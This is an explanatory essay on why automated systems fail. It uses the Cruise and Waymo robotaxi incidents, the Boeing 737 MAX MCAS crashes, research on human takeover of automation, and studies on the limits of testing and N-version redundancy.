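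Koopman uses Exponent's own calculations to reach a different conclusion. They show that the car could have avoided all contact by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. But the pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Koopman concedes that some delay may be unavoidable, and adds that even slightly earlier braking would probably have reduced her injuries.

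The case for braking even earlier is stronger. The Nissan hit her in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car travelled roughly 23 metres in that time, and Exponent's figures imply that it needed only about 6.5 metres to stop. If the software had taken a second to react to the Nissan's collision, the car would still have had about 15 metres left to stop. Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable is hard to reconcile with these figures. Its argument about human drivers is sounder, because it allows them two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake.

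The software did not react because it could not take the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian into account. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. Cruise employees later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman argues that a pedestrian being thrown into the next lane is quite foreseeable.

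He also criticises how the car approached the crosswalk. It sped up by 8 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back.

Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, warns against reducing the event to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", since a human driver hit her first and fled. He also criticises the heavy redactions and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The Nissan's driver clearly caused the first collision, but the second may still have been avoidable, and that driver's fault has little bearing on the dragging. Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated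 before driving on.

### When two functions conflict

Cruise's protocol had to reconcile clearing the road after a crash with keeping still when somebody might be hurt. Software engineers call the general problem feature interaction, in which functions that work separately can produce an unwanted result together.

The term "feature interaction" comes from telephone networks in the 1980s. Suppose a customer has both call waiting and a service that forwards calls when the line is busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting should play a tone, but the forwarding service should send the call elsewhere. Each function meets its own specification, but no specification covers what should happen when both are active.

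The same can happen in a car. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and a lorry travelling at the car's speed 10 metres behind. The car has one function to prevent collisions in front and another for collisions from behind.

The front function calculates that the car must brake at

20² / (2 × 40) = 5 metres per second squared

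or harder. The rear function assumes that the lorry driver will take one second to react and then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The lorry then needs 20 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 70 metres to stop. It has a 10-metre gap, so the car must use at least 60 metres, which means braking at no more than

20² / (2 × 60) ≈ 3.3 metres per second squared

No braking command satisfies both functions, so the software needs a rule for choosing.

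| Rule | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The front function has priority | 5 m/s² | The lorry hits the car while travelling 23 km/h faster |
| The rear function has priority | 3.3 m/s² | The car hits the vehicle ahead at 42 km/h, and the lorry probably then hits the car |
| The software takes the average | 4.2 m/s² | The car hits the vehicle ahead at 29 km/h as the lorry, going 16 km/h faster, hits it from behind |

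Which function should have priority depends on whether the process model is correct, and a priority rule cannot check that. Giving priority to the front function looks best here, but if the stationary vehicle is a phantom, that rule causes a needless crash, when the rear function's gentler braking would have let everybody stop safely.

The simplest common method for resolving conflicting commands is a fixed ranking, such as emergency braking always overriding cruise control. It is easy to understand and test, but engineers have to set the order before they know the situation. Another method is to carry out the most cautious command, such as the hardest braking. This works if one direction is always safer, but braking harder is not always safer when a lorry is close behind. Averaging the commands is worse for steering than for braking. If one function steers left around an obstacle and another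 steers right, the averaged command steers the vehicle straight into it.

Engineers can also allow only one function to be active at a time, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking. This removes the conflict, but also any protection the disabled function offered. Or they can have each function send requests to a central planner, which chooses an action based on the whole situation. A planner can choose actions that ranking the functions would not produce, such as changing lanes, but every function then depends on one process model.

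Every method requires somebody to notice that two functions can conflict. A car with 30 functions has 435 possible pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more functions. Functions can also interact outside the software, through the road or through people they all rely on.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of dark junctions, or before them with hazard lights flashing, so that other drivers had to swerve around the cars. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

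SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve them manually at least 63 times. At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative who told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

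Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the stoppages to a backlog of requests to remote assistants. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that some waited in the road for a reply. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

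An example with invented numbers shows how the backlog grows. If 20 assistants need 30 seconds for each check, they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 60 a minute, about 70 per cent more, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 stopped cars are blocking roads, and the last in the queue will wait another 15 minutes.

Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but the checks relied on the domain assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time. During a power cut, hundreds needed it at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first by treating dark junctions as four-way stops. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors that the trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening.

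Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could depend on freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Before Waymo published its explanation, he suspected that poor management of the queue might have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would have. Waymo has not released enough information to test this. It declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it had per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

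The same surge also affected the emergency line for reporting stalled cars. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016 should set a minimum level of safety that a stop must provide to count as a minimal risk condition. A car standing still in a traffic lane can look as if it has reached that condition. But he argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not may not qualify as level 4, the level at which the system handles its own fallback. He also reports that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition", which would not imply that the risk is minimal.

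Three days after the power cut, Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. By the time of a city hearing in March 2026, it had adjusted the driving software, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

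The update makes the cars somewhat less cautious. A remote check at a dark junction protects against cross traffic that does not stop, and a car that requests fewer checks relies more on its own perception and prediction. This is probably the right choice when hundreds of cars would otherwise block the streets, but Waymo has not published figures showing the effect on collisions.

Koopman's remedy for the Cruise dragging is for the car to wait briefly for a remote assistant, but cars waiting for remote assistants also jammed San Francisco during a power cut. The remedy can work as long as cars rarely ask for help. Injury collisions seldom happen to many cars at once, whereas a power cut affects a whole fleet. A car that gets no answer also needs another fallback. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. That type of manoeuvre had injured the pedestrian in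 2023, but it is sensible for a car that has not hit anybody.

The changes did not end the stalls. Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and San Francisco's mayor then asked California for statewide rules on automated vehicles at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly for the opposite problem of failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). There is no evidence that the power-cut update caused this failure.

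## Relying on a human to correct the software

Uber put an operator behind the wheel to correct its software, and Cruise and Waymo had remote staff to help their cars. Each company relied on the domain assumption that a person would notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

### The ironies of automation

Psychologists doubted this assumption long before there were automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where operators watched a computer run the process and stepped in when something went wrong. She argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept operators in practice.

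An operator's manual skill fades first. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice, and may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual from operators who are out of practice.

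Knowledge of the process fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act before building up that picture.

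Experiments from around 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect such events, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an alert operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, because engineers install computers to decide faster than a person and take more information into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold an aircraft level against a worsening imbalance until it no longer can, and then hand control to the pilots when the aircraft is already hard to fly.

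Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which it is not for an aircraft in flight. She said that failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response, and that if engineers cannot make this response reliable, they should not build a process whose failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, she suggested that operators regularly control the process by hand or practise on a simulator. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

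She bases her argument on earlier studies and does not try to show that automation causes more accidents overall. A system can become safer on average while its operators get worse at handling the emergencies that remain.

### Automation surprises

Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who knows when the computer can no longer control the system, airline pilots sometimes do not know what a working computer is doing. In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described such cases as automation surprises, in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did.

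*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how flight crews lose track of what the automation is doing. A pilot may enter a command in the wrong mode, or the system may change mode by itself, based on its internal logic and sensor readings. Crews seldom discover from the cockpit displays that their mental model of the system is now wrong. They usually find out when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, for instance by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

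Pilots described these incidents with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the crew does not fully understand it, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The burden also tends to grow in an emergency, when pilots have to gather more information and communicate more, and a system that is awkward to operate adds to that work. Training managers told the researchers that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than airlines had time for. Pilots learned a few basic modes in training and the rest on the job.

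Surprises were common in simulator studies and occurred occasionally on ordinary flights, mostly without consequences. Woods and Sarter credit pilots' expertise for how few became accidents. They attribute these accidents to breakdowns in coordination between pilots and automation, rather than to human error or too much automation. This explanation is a better guide to prevention than either label, but it could fit almost any accident in which a person was supervising a machine. Woods and Sarter report what pilots said and did, but not how often surprises lead to crashes.

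### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when asked to resume control in non-urgent conditions. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, many of them involving urgent situations, and found an average of roughly 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

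At 30 metres per second, a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds and 780 metres in 26. Designers who plan for the average driver will leave many people too little time to respond.

These studies usually measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel, so a quick response is not necessarily a good one. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steady their steering. That delay fits Bainbridge's point that a person taking over has to rebuild a picture of the situation.

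Most takeover experiments start with an alert, and participants know that they may have to take over. Control software that has misperceived its surroundings may not detect that anything is wrong, so it may not give an alert. The driver then has to notice the error first, which takes time that these experiments don't measure.

### What MCAS was for

Boeing's 737 MAX relied on pilots to correct a function that many of them did not know existed. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they tended to push the nose up. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains that, without the function, the control column would have felt lighter than the regulations allow as the aircraft approached a stall or manoeuvred sharply. Airliners rarely fly in these conditions,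 but manufacturers must still meet the rules for them.

Boeing's solution included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with smaller surfaces called elevators, which they move by pushing or pulling the control column. If the stabiliser is set too far nose-down, pilots have to keep pulling just to fly level, and eventually the elevators cannot counteract the stabiliser.

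MCAS was active only when pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. It took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

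Repeating the command makes sense if the sensor is right, because the aircraft is still close to stalling. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the cycle can continue indefinitely. Each command also moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. Suppose MCAS moves it 2.5 units towards nose-down each time and the pilots move it back by 2. The stabiliser ends each cycle half a unit further nose-down, or five units after ten cycles, even though the pilots have responded to every command.

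### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. Indonesian investigators found that somebody had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair and that nobody had noticed.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the crew faced. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

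When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS did it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS gave more than 20 further commands in six minutes. The crew countered each one but did not fully cancel the last few.

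On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault. After several unwanted movements of the stabiliser, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand, but they had needed several cycles to work out what was happening.

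Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of the fault to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which pilots use the cutout switches. The added details described the symptoms crews should expect, but the order left the software unchanged.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. This time the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right sensor's.

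The timeline below draws on *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), and on SKYbrary's summary of it, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The stabiliser scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, with 4 as neutral.

| Minutes and seconds after the stick shaker began | What happened | Stabiliser |
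|---|---|---|
| 0:39 | The autopilot engages on the captain's third attempt | 5.6, falling to 4.6 |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects; MCAS soon gives its first command, lasting nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 1:38 | MCAS gives a second command, and the captain counters it | 2.1 to 0.4, then back to 2.3 |
| 1:53 | The first officer announces the cutout | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | MCAS gives a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
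| 3:03 | The first officer offers to adjust the stabiliser by hand, but soon reports that it is not working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 4:37 | With the electric motor apparently back on, MCAS gives a fourth command | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 5:00 | The recording ends | About 1 |

The crew used the cutout switches, the central step of the procedure, but the stabiliser was still well below neutral. Both pilots had to pull on their columns to keep the aircraft from diving. Thrust remained at its take-off setting, so the aircraft kept accelerating, and higher speed makes both the column and the hand-operated trim wheel harder to move.

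About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric switches, which work only when the motor is connected. The crew had probably reconnected it to get some help. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down again. By the end, the aircraft was pointing 40 degrees below the horizon and descending at 33,000 feet a minute.

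The captain's first correction lasted about two seconds. His second lasted about nine seconds and moved the stabiliser by 1.9 units. At that rate, he would have needed to press the switch for about 12 seconds to reverse the first MCAS command, which had moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units in nine seconds.

The process model contained a false angle of attack, which was a misperception. The decision rule was mis-specified because it let one sensor trigger repeated commands without adequately limiting their total effect. The dive was also a side behaviour, since Boeing had added the function to give the control column the right feel.

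### Why Boeing expected pilots to cope

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classed this hazard as "major" for normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic" on a four-level scale. A major hazard has a remote probability and may reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. The class determines how strict the safety requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

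Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions about pilots. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened on Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | Pulling on the column kept the aircraft almost level at first, but did not solve the problem |
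| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The captain pulled with a force of more than 90 pounds (400 newtons) |
| Pilots immediately adjust the stabiliser to remove heavy control forces | The first adjustment was too short, and the aircraft never returned to balance |
| Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised | The crew announced the cutout roughly 40 seconds after the first MCAS command |

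Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser when the pilots used their switches and started again five seconds after they let go, so each correction seemed to work for a while.

Boeing had kept the assumptions through an important design change. It first developed MCAS for higher speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds. Its pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and the company kept the same hazard classification.

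### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses by moving the simulator's stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping, all of which point to the stabiliser.

The tests did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On the real aircraft, the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude calculations also used data from this sensor, so the fault made the control column vibrate and triggered messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Most of these symptoms appeared before MCAS activated. They suggested a stall or an instrument fault, and each had its own checklist.

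Boeing said it had wanted to study how pilots respond to unwanted MCAS movement, whatever its cause. That is a reasonable way to find out whether pilots can physically counter the movement, but not whether they will recognise it among other warnings, because the cause determines which warnings they get. The NTSB found the same gap in Boeing's written safety analysis.

The crews also lacked a message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to display this message, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

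The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes. The weakness in the approval process was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop such methods and to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault could produce.

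### Design or crew?

Investigators agree that MCAS set off the Ethiopian accident, but disagree about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's final report gave only one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands that followed the false sensor reading. None of the ten contributing factors it listed concerned the crew's performance. They included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the untested combination of alerts and Boeing's failure to cover MCAS in pilot training.

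The NTSB (2022) took the "unusual step" of publishing its comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out. It believed the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It wanted the report to name the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust as a cause, and the airline's failure to prepare them as a contributing factor.

France's investigation agency, the BEA, focused on the period before MCAS first activated. The stick shaker should have prompted the crew to carry out the stall-recovery procedure, and the conflicting airspeed readings required a separate checklist. Both require pilots to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot and left the autothrottle on. The BEA judged that the first officer, who had only 361 hours of flying experience, seemed overwhelmed from the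 moment the stick shaker began.

The agency also criticised the airline for sending out information about MCAS only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had understood it.

This criticism is most persuasive on thrust, which the crew did not reduce even after an overspeed warning. A slower aircraft would have been easier to control. But the false sensor data had stopped the autothrottle from reducing power after take-off, as it normally would. The crew therefore had to notice that a routine automatic action had not happened, while also dealing with a stall warning and an aircraft that was pitching down. Woods and Sarter's account of automation surprises describes this problem closely.

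The BEA also reports that pilots in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. Those pilots presumably knew what they were about to face, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a crew taken by surprise would respond.

According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the French and American investigators do not dispute Boeing's role in the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance mattered more than the design.

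The critics are right that the Ethiopian report should have examined the crew's actions, particularly because the airline had received instructions about this fault four months earlier. The report does not explain why those instructions did not work. But showing that a crew could have recovered does not justify a design that relied on them to do so. The NTSB itself had found in 2019 that none of the three crews who faced the fault, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail to respond correctly, but they are enough to show that Boeing could not assume pilots would do so.

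### The redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The agency required Boeing to ensure that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

The revised software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and prevents MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by far more in both accidents. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it no longer resets when pilots use the trim switches. The software also limits MCAS commands so that the elevators have enough power for pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone.

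Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the aircraft may lose MCAS when one fails. The control column may then feel too light near a stall, which is much less dangerous than repeated nose-down commands.

While reviewing the wider system, Boeing and the FAA found another extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required pilots to react in time. Boeing added a monitor so that the two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands and stop any wrong ones. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement message work on every aircraft. Airlines had to test both sensors before returning an aircraft to service.

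Boeing and the FAA tested how two-person crews, including airline pilots of varying experience, responded to simulated failures. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the 737 MAX. Pilots still need this training because a faulty sensor can trigger a false stall warning and conflicting speed readings even if MCAS does not activate.

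## Why testing and redundancy leave dangerous faults behind

If people cannot reliably correct software while it runs, engineers can still test it until it stops failing, or add computers so that a majority outvotes one that goes wrong. Both methods work well against hardware that breaks, but less well against design errors, which include all software errors.

### How much testing would be enough?

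Suppose that driving a car carries a probability p of a death in each mile. The probability of covering n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A clean record is good evidence only if a more dangerous car would probably not have achieved it. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, engineers must drive so far that a car with rate p would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

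e^(−pn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million miles takes about three million miles without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

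This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate precisely, or to show that it was safer than human drivers.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
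| Its rate to within 20%, if it is as safe as human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure with a large fleet of self-driving cars, but deaths are so rare that Kalra and Paddock concluded developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone.

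Aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure of an airliner system per billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. The target is not excessive, because 1,000 aircraft meeting it for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure for that one system, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

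Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines whether engineers could shorten testing by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the reliability that flight controls need after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal running speed. Faster testing helps less with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, than with a program that receives one a day.

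Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Anyone who is confident after a thousand hours of testing that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test, such as experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini found that such experience could justify only modest claims.

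Both papers conclude that testing cannot demonstrate such extreme reliability in complex software. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: accept a lower target or give up measuring. The aviation industry largely chose the second. Its software guidance prescribes how to develop and check programs but sets no failure rate for software errors, because its writers did not trust the available methods for estimating one.

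Britain's nuclear regulator told plant designers in its guidelines never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. About 30,000 failure-free tests can support a claim at that level. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers should quantify software reliability where they can, since otherwise they may miss chances to reduce risk, but accepts that this will not be practical in every case.

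### What a clean record leaves out

The formula treats every mile as a fresh trial with the same probability of failure. That requires the software to stay the same and the test miles to resemble the miles the car will drive later. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini making this point about the RAND figures in an email discussion.

Test miles are seldom fully representative, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen well below that by 2013, largely because vehicles became safer.

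After an update, the miles already driven are weaker evidence of safety because an earlier version of the software drove them. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. The only way they saw to be sure that it had not was to run the new version for a long time. A hypothetical fleet drives 20 million miles a month and is updated monthly. Even if nobody dies, each version's own record shows only that its death rate is probably below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate.

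Engineers can reasonably keep some of the evidence from miles driven before a software update if they can show that the update does not affect the driving, for example because it only changes the colour of a menu. But their conclusion then depends on an analysis of the software, which may be wrong, as well as on the miles driven. Keeping the earlier evidence is particularly hard to justify for a retrained neural network, because training on new examples of cyclists may change how the software responds to pedestrians.

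### The long tail

Testing finds common problems first and leaves a "long tail" of situations that are each very rare but may together be frequent.

Two hypothetical cars each crash once in a million miles. Car A mishandles ten situations that each occur once in 10 million miles, while Car B mishandles 10,000 situations that each occur once in 10 billion miles. Whenever a test car crashes, engineers perfectly correct how it handles that situation, and nothing else changes.

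| Test miles | Share of car A's crash rate that remains | Share of car B's crash rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | Less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 billion | Practically none | 90% |

Car B has about ten crashes in its first 10 million miles, almost certainly each in a different situation. The engineers fix the fault behind every one, but the car is hardly any safer because 9,990 other situations can still make it crash.

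Testing improves software quickly at first and then slowly, because some faults cause failures often and others rarely. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a military command system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

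The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a single improvement can resolve many rare situations. A detector that recognises any solid object in the road does not need separate training on sofas, ladders and escaped horses. Engineers can also simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them. Simulation helps with situations that someone has thought of or a program can generate, provided the simulated sensors and people behave realistically.

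Long service without a failure does not rule one out either. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes became unavailable. The crew braked hard with the pedals and stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) states that the software had already supported more than 8.7 million flights with no similar failure reported. By the formula above, that record could only show that such a failure was rarer than about one in three million flights.

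### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The A330's three computers failed together, as Ariane's identical backup computers had done. One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

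The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, and programmers may make the same mistakes because they find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. An earlier experiment had helped to debug the specification they all used. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program.

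The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain so large a difference.

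Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and some students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. The versions with common faults came from both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain all of those faults.

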